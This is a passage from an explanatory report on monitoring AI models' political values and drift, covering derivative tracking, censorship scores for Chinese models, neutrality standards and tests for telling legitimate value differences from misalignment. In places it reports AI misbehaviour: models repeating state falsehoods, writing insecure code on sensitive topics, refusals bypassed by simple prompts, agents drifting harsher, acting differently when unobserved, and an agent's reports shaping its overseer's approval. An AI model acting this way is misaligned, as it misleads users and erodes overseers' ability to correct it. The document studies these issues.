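Fan and colleagues tested a small sample of small models, none with more than 12 billion parameters. They ran the models in compressed form and changed four of the five benchmarks from their standard versions. They also limited each answer to 64 tokens, roughly fifty words. A model that wrote an explanation before its answer may have been cut off and marked wrong, which could account for some of the largest drops.

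The 8-point figure is not an estimate of drift in derivatives, because the benchmarks don't measure ideology or an agent's conduct at work, and a new generation usually differs from the last by more than a derivative differs from its parent. The study supports Fan and colleagues' narrower conclusion that a score applies only to the exact version tested. They recommend that developers publish the version's hash and the test date with every score.

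### How censored are Chinese open-weight models?

CAISI has measured political answers directly. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models it used for comparison. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI had an interest in the result and chose which narratives to look for, though this doesn't make the measurement wrong. A test for CCP narratives also can't detect a slant towards the US government.

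In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on questions from a dataset that lists CCP talking points for each question. The "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of a question's listed talking points that the model's answer agrees with, averaged over all the questions. For example, if a question about Taiwan has four listed talking points and the answer agrees with one, that answer scores 25%.

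Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. An auditor who asked only in English would have missed most of the effect.

A model could score 26% by repeating about a quarter of the talking points on every question, or all of them on about a quarter of the questions, so the score doesn't show what share of its answers the model censored. A model that declines to answer repeats no talking points, so by this definition it could score lower than one that gives a partly slanted answer.

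Some of the gap between Kimi's Chinese and English answers may come from its training data, so the gap also doesn't prove that Moonshot AI trained the model to behave this way. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also took a line closer to Beijing's when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English. A study in *Nature* suggests this happens because text from Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence answers about China. CAISI's comparison includes GPT-5, an American model whose score in Chinese gives some idea of how much of the gap comes from the language alone.

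Questions about China may reveal only part of the effect. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers left out the country they were asked about.

CAISI's results can't yet be used to track drift. CAISI added questions and talking points between the DeepSeek and Kimi tests, and warns that the scores are not directly comparable. Its published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, cover capability and cost, and those for Kimi K3 cover cyber capabilities. Neither includes a CCP alignment score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes that model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed, but this doesn't measure its political answers.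 Asking every downloadable version the same set of questions would measure whether these models are becoming more censored, but not whether values that a state requires are a legitimate difference.

### Do derivatives keep the original's censorship?

Many people will use Chinese models through derivatives, and the evidence on whether derivatives inherit the original models' censorship is mixed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company. CTGT trained a student model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt concerned China and the other was similar but didn't mention it. AI models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers.

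The student did not inherit the censorship, though the researchers had thought it might inherit some. When they asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence the camps existed. The student answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

The experiment covered only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT designed the student for financial reasoning, so its training may have included little about Chinese politics. The student may also have kept what it already knew about China. CTGT sells distilled models and would benefit if customers worried less about them, although the ones it sells are not based on Chinese models.

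By contrast, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that, in its tests, developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance of opinion embedded in them.

Both findings could be right, because the derivatives may have been made in different ways. A developer who further trains a Chinese model starts with its weights, including the effects of any political training. A distilled model can have entirely different weights and learn only from the examples it is trained on. If this explains the different findings, a distilled model would tend to lose any trait that its training examples don't show, while a further-trained model would tend to keep it. Nobody has tested this on enough models for a buyer to rely on it, so a buyer who wants to know how a derivative answers political questions has to test that derivative.

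### Where could a monitor look?

To test derivatives, a monitor first has to find them. Each place where it could look shows only part of what is happening:

| Place | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope | Published files, upload dates, downloads and the parent model, if the uploader names one | Who runs the model and for what; models that nobody published |
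| Hosting companies | Which models customers rent, how heavily they use them and, where contracts allow, their requests | Models that people run on their own machines |
| Agent platforms | The instructions, tools, memory and actions of agents on the platform | Agents elsewhere; changes to a model that another company hosts |
| Operators | Everything their own agent reads and does | Other operators' agents; what a contractor did to the model before delivery |
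| Incident reports | Harm that someone noticed, traced to a model and reported | Gradual changes, and harm that nobody connected with a model |

Tse and colleagues regard repositories and hosting platforms as the places where oversight of open-weight models happens, because researchers can find and inspect models there. But these sites have trouble keeping track of the models they host. A developer's restrictions on how its model is used don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a derivative. Casper and colleagues add that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break the platforms' rules.

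Hosting companies see actual use, but their customers may not be typical. Longpre and colleagues decided against using figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, because its selection of models and its user base were limited and its figures overrepresented models that customers couldn't easily reach elsewhere.

Tse and colleagues also suggest using indirect evidence. A provider that sees a new form of abuse on a closed model can warn others that people may be doing the same with open-weight models. This makes sense for misuse, since the same people may try both kinds of model. It is less useful for detecting drift. If agents on a closed model become harsher after months of working on fraud cases, that is a reason to test similar agents on open-weight models, but it doesn't show that any of them has changed.

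Incident reports are least useful for detecting changes in a model's values. If an insurer's agent becomes slightly more suspicious of people who lose receipts, each rejected claim may look reasonable by itself. The insurer could see the pattern in its records, but a customer would see only their own claim.

### Can a monitor tell where a model came from?

A monitor needs to know a derivative model's parent, because the parent is the natural reference for measuring drift. The repository page may name the parent, but the uploader can leave it out or get it wrong. A hash identifies only exact copies, since compressing the file or training the model for a single step changes the hash. Researchers have therefore developed methods for identifying a model's parent that might still work after the model has changed.

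Casper and colleagues describe three ways to add a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model. A developer can add it to the program that turns the model's calculations into text, but anyone who runs the model can replace that program. Training the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, or adding a faint pattern to the weights, creates a mark that is harder to remove because it is part of the model.

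Further training, compression and merging all alter a model's weights, and can make current watermarks undetectable. Distillation is a more basic problem for watermarks stored in the weights, because it trains a separate "student" model that has its own weights. Some watermarks withstand several kinds of change, but a combination of changes may defeat them. A developer could make the watermark stronger, but this might make it easier to find or affect how the model works.

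Heritage inference, which traces a model to its parent, requires no mark. Separately trained models have unrelated weights even if they behave alike, while a model trained a little further keeps weights close to its parent's. Researchers have used such similarities to reconstruct family trees from the weights alone, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Most of this work assumes that each derivative has one parent with the same internal structure, but a merged model has several parents, and a distilled one may have a different structure. Casper and colleagues mention a new method that compares models without using their weights and might help with distillation. People can also deliberately disguise a model's origin.

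These comparisons become harder as the number of models grows. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n models, so comparing all 12,360 repositories in the 10a Labs count would take about 76 million comparisons. Even if the test wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a thousand, it would produce roughly 76,000 false matches. A monitor can avoid most of this work by comparing each new model only with a list of well-known originals, but it would then miss models descended from less familiar ones.

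Proof of training is a more ambitious method, in which the developer creates a cryptographic record that lets others verify that training followed a stated process, for example that it left out a certain dataset, without seeing the data. At present this takes too much computation for large models. It also works best for simple facts about the data, and a developer could not easily use it to prove that it had trained a model to be fair to claimants.

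Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the documentation they examined for the ten most downloaded model families. Even a complete family tree would show only which models are related. It could help a monitor choose which models to test and what to compare them with, but a model closely related to a well-behaved one may still behave badly.

### A sampling plan for public derivatives

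Nobody can test every public derivative, and Casper and colleagues describe the evaluation of thousands of models as an unsolved problem. A monitor could still learn a good deal from a sample. For the derivatives of one widely used language model, it might proceed as follows:

1. List the derivatives each month, using the parents that uploaders name, keyword searches and comparisons of weights.
2. Group copies of the same model together. In the 10a Labs count there were more than twice as many copies as originals, so a sample that ignored this would mostly test the same models again. The monitor should still test some compressed copies, because compression can change behaviour.
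3. Test all the most downloaded derivatives, a random sample of the rest, and an extra sample of models whose makers say they changed the safeguards or political content.
4. Put the same questions and tasks to the parent and the derivatives, in the languages that people use with them, on the same equipment and with the same judge.
5. Keep a copy of every tested model with its hash. Of the three accounts that made over half of the copies in the 10a Labs count, one has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models.

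Testing the most downloaded models each week would cover those that people are likely to download, but not most of the hundreds of thousands of less popular models, which the random sample can include. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models of each week for 265 weeks. Because many stayed on the list for a long time, this came to only 2,875 models, which accounted for half of all downloads. After the first week, an average of about ten new models joined the list each week, few enough for a small team to test.

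A random sample can put an upper limit on how common a change is. If a share p of derivatives has changed, the chance of finding none of them in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A monitor that tests 300 derivatives and finds no change can be 95% confident that at most about 1% have changed, which would be 500 models in a population of 50,000. The limit is somewhat higher in practice because the test will miss some real changes.

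The work is considerable but feasible. With ten topics and 74 answers on each, as in the earlier example, 300 models would produce 222,000 answers. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 of the 300 would trigger an alarm by chance, so the monitor should retest any model that triggers one before reporting drift. This plan would measure political answers, and a monitor might reserve the more expensive realistic tasks for the most downloaded models and those whose answers had changed.

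The plan can't cover derivatives that nobody has published, such as the contractor's model in the insurer's branch offices. A larger sample of public derivatives wouldn't solve this, because private ones may differ systematically from them. For example, a company that trains a model on its customers' files has good reason not to publish it. The plan also can't cover an agent whose weights are unchanged but whose notes or instructions have altered its decisions.

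For these systems, an outside monitor can publish its test and the parent model's results, and operators can run the same test on their own agents. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test a model again whenever its training data, training method, structure or tools change, or the way it is released changes. An operator could follow the same rule and also retest when an agent's instructions or memory change. Outsiders would learn the results only if the operator ran the test and shared them.

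## By what standard should a model's values be judged?

Suppose a chatbot used to answer "Should the minimum wage go up?" by setting out the arguments on both sides, and now it usually supports raising it. Monitoring can show that the answers have changed, but judging whether they have improved requires a standard. Proposed standards include political neutrality, the developer's own written rules, public opinion, fair representation of different views, and the values of a state. Most of the evidence concerns chatbots' political answers, not agents' conduct at work.

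### Political neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They think it is desirable because a neutral system leaves people free to make up their own minds and treats their views with equal respect. They add that it is hard to know which political view is best, and that the public already expects some neutrality from universities, the media and government.

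But they argue that nobody can achieve it completely:

- Neutrality depends on values of its own, such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view between left and right is also a political position.
- Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

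Neutrality is also technically difficult to achieve, because models learn from texts and human ratings that have leanings. A model's answers also vary, so one that is neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The political middle depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, and researchers compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's parties. All the models except Grok were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. The same texts might look far from the middle in Texas, where the parties and their disputes are different.

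These arguments show that no model can be perfectly neutral, but they don't show that all models are equally partial. Fisher and colleagues agree, and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may not get information they need, such as what their rights are |
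| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The facts can imply a view, as when quoting the present budget seems to endorse it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't adapt to a user's needs |
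| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | It may reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings | Users have to know the leanings, and may get contradictory answers |

Developers can't adopt all eight, because some conflict. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit in which Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask it the same questions from their own accounts just before the US midterm elections. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of a user, its answers moved towards that user's party by roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. That shift is a small failure by the standard of uniform neutrality but a small success by the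 standard of reflective neutrality.

By the standard of neutrality through diversity, two models with opposite biases can be better than two that share a bias. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study by Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. Convovo asked two models, through the programming interfaces that developers use, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. Neither model is a neutral adviser, but together they offer more diversity than two models that both favour Democrats. That helps only the voters who consult both or who know which way each one leans.

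The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to choose when Convovo first asked them the same question. This refusal may be fragile. Parikh said that simple prompts could get around it. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that when the Princeton researchers repeated their audit a week after the election, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers to questions about voting, compared with 2 of 576 in the first audit. Most of the 34 favoured Democrats. The second audit asked whom the participant "should have" voted for instead of whom to vote for, which may explain the increase. The researchers describe the results of both audits as preliminary.

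### How developers test for even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI have each turned neutrality into something they can score. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test made up of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. The tasks also include stories, jokes, analysis and direct questions about the model's opinion. Another model grades the answers on three things:

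- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests get equally helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

In November 2025, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without added instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came on requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of something.

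OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a neutral prompt is about the border's role in security and the economy, while a charged one begins "Our country is being invaded". OpenAI uses a grading model to check each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason.

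Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the worst case, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, nearly a tenth of the political ones could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

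A model can do well on Anthropic's main measure by writing two one-sided essays of equal quality. Only 35% of Sonnet 4.5's answers acknowledged an opposing view. OpenAI's test instead grades each answer separately, so it would detect a model that volunteers its opinions, even if the model does so equally often for both sides.

Each company also used one of its own models as the grader. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

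Both tests focus on American politics and miss some of what users experience. Anthropic's uses one short prompt at a time, and OpenAI's leaves out web search. But Parikh found that ChatGPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes and crime. ChatGPT also searched more for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their opponents. Such search choices could slant an answer even if it describes its sources fairly.

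### The developer's own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and says that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. Anthropic trains Claude to act in line with its document, which it calls a constitution.

A published document is an attractive standard because anyone can read in advance what the developer intended. If a model departs from it, the developer can't easily claim that the behaviour was deliberate. People often confuse the complaint that a model broke its developer's rules with the complaint that the rules are bad, and a published document helps them tell the two apart. For example, someone who dislikes Anthropic's policy of avoiding unsolicited political opinions can still check whether Claude follows it.

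Andrew Hall, whose lab ran the experiment on overworked agents, objects that Anthropic alone controls its constitution. He told Gilson that the constitution lists values Anthropic wants Claude to hold, but places no limits on what Claude or Anthropic can do. If Anthropic changed the constitution in June to allow political opinions, a model that began giving them in July would still comply with it. Hall wants stronger constitutions with some separation of powers, so that the company that builds the AI can't rewrite the rules by itself.

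A monitor can partly answer this objection by keeping dated copies of the rules. It can then score the model's July answers against both the January and the July rules, and report whether the model or the rules changed. This makes a change visible, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop it, which is what Hall is asking for.

The rules may also not apply to a particular agent. Anthropic's standards for political even-handedness cover its own platforms, but businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy. A campaign group's agent may therefore argue for one side without breaking any rule.

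### The opinions of the public

Another approach is to compare a model's answers with those of a population. OpinionQA (Santurkar et al., 2023) does this with American opinion surveys, and GlobalOpinionQA extends this to other countries. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists both as widely used benchmarks. Work from around 2023, including OpinionQA, found that many models skewed towards the views of people who were liberal, wealthy, white, male and American.

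The democratic case for this standard is that no company or expert has to decide which views are right. If 60% of people support a policy and 30% oppose it, the model's answers should divide in the same way. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim as a model that is as likely to give any particular answer to a question as the population is. The paper recommends comparing the whole spread of answers, because a divided public and an indifferent one can have the same average.

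Matching the public's distribution of opinions is clearly useful when researchers want a model to simulate a survey. It makes less sense for a chatbot that advises individuals, because a user who asks once gets one answer, in effect drawn at random from the nation's opinions, and may never hear the others. Common opinions can also be harmful, and a model that matches the public repeats them as often as the public holds them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest excluding unreasonable answers first, but then somebody has to decide what is unreasonable, which this standard was supposed to avoid. They also ask whose opinions a system like ChatGPT should match, given that people all over the world use it.

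### Representing disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism. Matching a population is one, which they call distributional pluralism. The other two are Overton pluralism, where a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and steerable pluralism, where it faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies. They argue that the usual way of training models on human preferences fits the models to an average and treats disagreement as noise. They also present early evidence that this training makes models match populations less well.

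Under **Overton pluralism**, a model should give all the reasonable answers to a question that has no single correct one. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

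When a model presents several views, users have to weigh them and are less likely to adopt whichever one the model would have picked. Some researchers think ordinary training already encourages this, because long answers tend to mention a few perspectives. Others train for it directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to teach even a single small model to cover the range of views. The main difficulty is deciding how wide that range should be, since the model may present fringe claims as equal to well-supported ones if it includes too much, or exclude people with unpopular opinions if it includes too little.

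**Steerable pluralism** suits people who don't share a model's default outlook. A model is of little use to them if training has fixed it so firmly in one perspective that nobody can steer it. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI makes a similar case for letting users adjust ChatGPT's tone and instructions, but insists that these controls "don't change the facts". Critics worry about which perspectives to allow and about stereotyping, since the instruction "answer as a conservative" can produce a caricature.

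A model can also follow the instruction badly. Hall told Gilson about a study of voting advice in Japan, in which every model told users with left-of-centre views to vote for the Communist Party. The major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI models from their content, while the party's newspaper kept its archives open. The models tailored their advice to left-of-centre voters, but drew on a very lopsided set of sources.

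Steerability is probably the most relevant of the three for agents at work. An insurer wants its claims agent to apply the insurer's priorities, not the average citizen's. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one area of work, models made similarly accurate decisions but differed greatly in how closely their decision process followed the organisation's policy. An insurer that checked only whether claims were paid correctly might therefore miss that its agent was weighing the wrong things.

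### The values of a state

Some governments set the standard themselves. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. One argument for such rules is that a government is responsible for public order, which a service with hundreds of millions of users can affect. Another is that a foreign model reflects assumptions that nobody in the country chose.

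A government can use this standard to protect itself from criticism, and can end up requiring falsehoods. Defenders may point out that every state restricts some speech, but a law against incitement to violence doesn't require anyone to deny that a massacre took place.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, calls for US standards that would test models for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as well as for security weaknesses such as hidden backdoors. Such alignment would count against a model, which would have to pass the tests to be considered safe. The article judges that no Chinese model would come close to passing.

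The article argues that running a Chinese model on American computers stops data from reaching China but leaves the model's political training in place. Such a model may still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre or present Beijing's territorial claims as settled. As companies build these models into search engines and office software, Beijing's version of history could become the default. The article also cites a finding by CrowdStrike, a security company, that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt included topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

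A test for alignment with an adversary can penalise a true or defensible answer only because the adversary would agree with it. The test would also change whenever the government's list of adversaries changed. The article partly addresses these problems by proposing the same standards for American and foreign models, but the standards would still single out the views of America's opponents. A test for factual errors would catch a denial of the massacre regardless of who benefits from it. It would be less useful against a model that states only facts but consistently selects those that favour Beijing. The article's claim that this alignment deepens with every new Chinese model is also too strong, since CAISI's scores from different tests aren't directly comparable.

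The United States also has a rule for its government's purchases, a July 2025 executive order that aims to keep "woke" AI out of federal agencies. That October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it still wasn't clear how companies could comply.

### Does neutrality conflict with truth?

If the facts favour one side of a dispute, a model that treats both sides equally will mislead its users. Fisher and colleagues add, citing several studies, that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints. A developer who wants equal coverage of each viewpoint may then have to use less reliable material, including misinformation. But evidence of these differences does not establish that making a model more even-handed makes it less accurate.

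The system card for Mythos 5.1 offers a weak test of the second claim. The model scored 3.4 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on even-handedness, while its net accuracy on factual questions fell slightly, within the margin of error, so any trade-off between the two was small. However, those questions weren't specifically political, and Anthropic changed many other things between the two models.

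Clearer evidence shows that models can be neutral about the wrong things. Fisher and colleagues asked several models questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, having decided beforehand that a direct answer was best. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%. This is a fault only if human rights are not up for debate, which is itself a value judgement. The models are also old, and GPT-4o classified the answers, agreeing with human checkers 75% of the time.

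Developers try to avoid the conflict by limiting where neutrality applies. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But Anthropic's test gives higher scores to models that offer similarly strong evidence for both sides of a pair, so an honest model could lose points when one side has better evidence.

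Sorensen and colleagues' definitions have a related problem. They count an answer as reasonable if large parts of the population agree with it, so a popular falsehood could qualify unless someone can conclusively refute it. This makes questions about climate change difficult. The researchers suggest that the model state how much support each answer has, but they note that models struggle to do this reliably.

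### Judging the minimum-wage answers

Imagine that a monitor asks a chatbot about raising the minimum wage 100 times in January and 100 times in July. In January, every answer sets out both sides without a verdict. In July, 62 answers support a rise, 28 oppose it and 10 set out both sides. A survey finds that 60% of the public support a rise, 30% oppose it and 10% are undecided.

One simple way to measure the distance between the chatbot and the public is to add up the differences in each category and halve the total:

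January: (60 + 30 + 90) / 2 = 90

July: (2 + 2 + 0) / 2 = 2

In January, 90 of the 100 answers would have had to change to match the public. In July only two would. The other standards give different verdicts on the same change:

| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bias test | Worse | The chatbot now presents political opinions as its own |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Mostly unaffected | It may still write equally good essays for both sides, though its answers to opinion questions could lower the score |
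| Developer's rules that call for balance | Worse | Most answers now take a side, which would be acceptable only if the developer had changed the rules |
| Matching the public | Much better | The distance fell from 90 to 2 |
| Presenting all reasonable views | Worse | Most users now hear one side |
| Steerability | Unknown | Nobody asked the chatbot to answer from a particular perspective |
| A state that requires support for the rise | Better, but still a failure | 28 answers oppose the policy |

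Judging truthfulness requires a closer reading, because the question asks both how many jobs a rise would eliminate, which is a factual matter, and whether higher pay is worth those losses, which is a value judgement. Suppose most good studies of a rise this size found small losses, and January's answers gave the few exceptions equal space. If July's answers describe the research accurately, they are more truthful about jobs but less neutral about policy. If they support the rise by leaving out the exceptions, they are both less truthful and less neutral.

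When a monitor publishes only a bias score, readers can judge the model only by the standard used to compute that score. If the monitor also publishes the model's answers, readers who prefer another standard can rescore them.

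## How could a monitor tell a legitimate difference in values from misalignment?

The insurer's claims agent might reject claims that lack receipts because the directors ordered it to, or because it picked up the habit from its own notes. Its decisions could be identical in both cases, so a monitor can't tell from them which has happened.

The same is true of opinions. A political campaign's agent is doing its job when it writes that taxes are too high, but a tax office's agent is not if it adds that sentence to a payment reminder. The content of a view is seldom enough to show that a system is misaligned, and mainly in extreme cases, such as an agent that advises customers to electrocute themselves.

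Some automated methods check only content. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a program that compares the values expressed in a text with a list of target values. It counts any value that differs from its target as misaligned and marks it for addition, removal or reversal. This is reasonable if someone entitled to set the targets has set them and keeps them up to date. But if the insurer's directors changed their policy in June and nobody updated the list, the program would flag the agent for following the new policy.

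### Five tests

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a reason to look beyond the content of values. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else of it, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building that theory into AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it. He asks instead which principles people could fairly agree on, and considers three ways to find them: looking for principles that different traditions already share, asking what people would choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, and letting people adopt principles through debate and voting.

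Gabriel was writing about how to choose principles for AI, not how to monitor it. But his argument suggests that a monitor should ask how a change came about and what people can do about it. Five tests follow from this:

- **Authority:** did someone entitled to make the change make it?
- **Disclosure:** do the people it affects know about it?
- **Disagreement:** do reasonable people disagree about the question, or is it a matter of fact or of firm limits?
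- **Consistency:** does the system behave the same way when it thinks nobody is watching?
- **Correction:** does the system keep to its task and accept correction?

Each of these tests can give the wrong answer, so a monitor needs to know how each one fails.

### Who made the change?

An agent acts on behalf of other people, so its priorities should be theirs. Several parties usually have a say in those priorities. The developer sets outer limits, the insurer chooses the agent's priorities within them, and a customer can direct the agent within the insurer's rules. To apply the authority test, a monitor needs a dated record of who approved what.

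The test fails when someone with authority gives an order that nobody has the right to give. Gabriel argues that governing a territory does not give a government the right to decide how AI is used there, and that wide local support does not excuse oppressive practices. Similarly, a memo signed by the insurer's directors can't make it legitimate to reject claims from one ethnic group.

The test can also fail because the agent has influenced the people who approve its conduct. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI systems can change the preferences of the people they serve. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them will make him want more. The first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. The total is positive by the third, so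 a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each moment by the preferences he has then, will show them to him, and he will approve afterwards.

It is hard to say which version of Bob should judge this. A system that counts only his original preferences will hold him to them even when he has good reasons to change his mind, while one that counts only his final preferences is free to influence him in any way that ends in approval. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find flaws in each. Some reward influence that people might object to, and others are so cautious that the system can often do nothing.

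They also find that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. For example, if Bob dreaded exercise until the system got him used to it, many people would think the system had helped him.

One of the cautious rules accepts a system's behaviour only if it is "unambiguously desirable":

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here θ is one possible state of the person's preferences, π is the system's behaviour, π₀ is doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total satisfaction as judged by θ. The condition is that every version of the person must find the system at least as good as no system. The system in Bob's example fails this condition because the original Bob would rather have no recommendations than conspiracy theories.

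Something similar could happen at the insurer. Suppose the agent's weekly reports dwell on fraud, and in July the claims director, who has read them all, signs a stricter rule about receipts. The agent is now authorized to be strict, but its reports helped bring the rule about. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system. A monitor could therefore ask whether the director would have signed the rule after seeing only the raw claims figures. It could also ask whether the rule seems acceptable under January's priorities as well as July's.

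A "no" to either question is a good reason to have someone who has not been reading the agent's reports review the approval. It doesn't prove manipulation, because the director may have learned something from accurate reports.

### Do the people affected know?

People who don't know about a change can't deliberate about it or endorse it, and they can't object to it, stop using the system because of it or appeal against the resulting decisions. Gabriel distinguishes between principles that someone can justify and principles that people have actively endorsed, and suggests that endorsement through a democratic process can make decisions about AI legitimate. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favours principles that emerge from fair social deliberation.

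Disclosure has to reach the people the system affects, who may not be its customers. An insurer may learn from the developer's changelog that the model has changed, but a claimant with a burst pipe won't read it. Disclosure also lets the monitor compare the agent's conduct with what the operator announced.

A legitimate change can still fail this test. If the insurer published exactly which patterns trigger its fraud checks, fraudsters would avoid them. It could instead tell customers that the checks exist and give the details to an independent reviewer. A change can also pass the test and be wrong. An insurer could openly announce that it would reject every claim from a poor district, and the policy would still be unfair.

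### Do reasonable people disagree about the question?

*Position* (2026), a paper on which human values AI should follow, treats a difference in values as legitimate if no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct and a system could take either side while remaining accurate, competent, honest and lawful. Whether to put economic growth or conservation first is one example. The paper adds that adapting to such differences is part of competence, since career advice that assumes everyone is an individualist will be bad for people who aren't.

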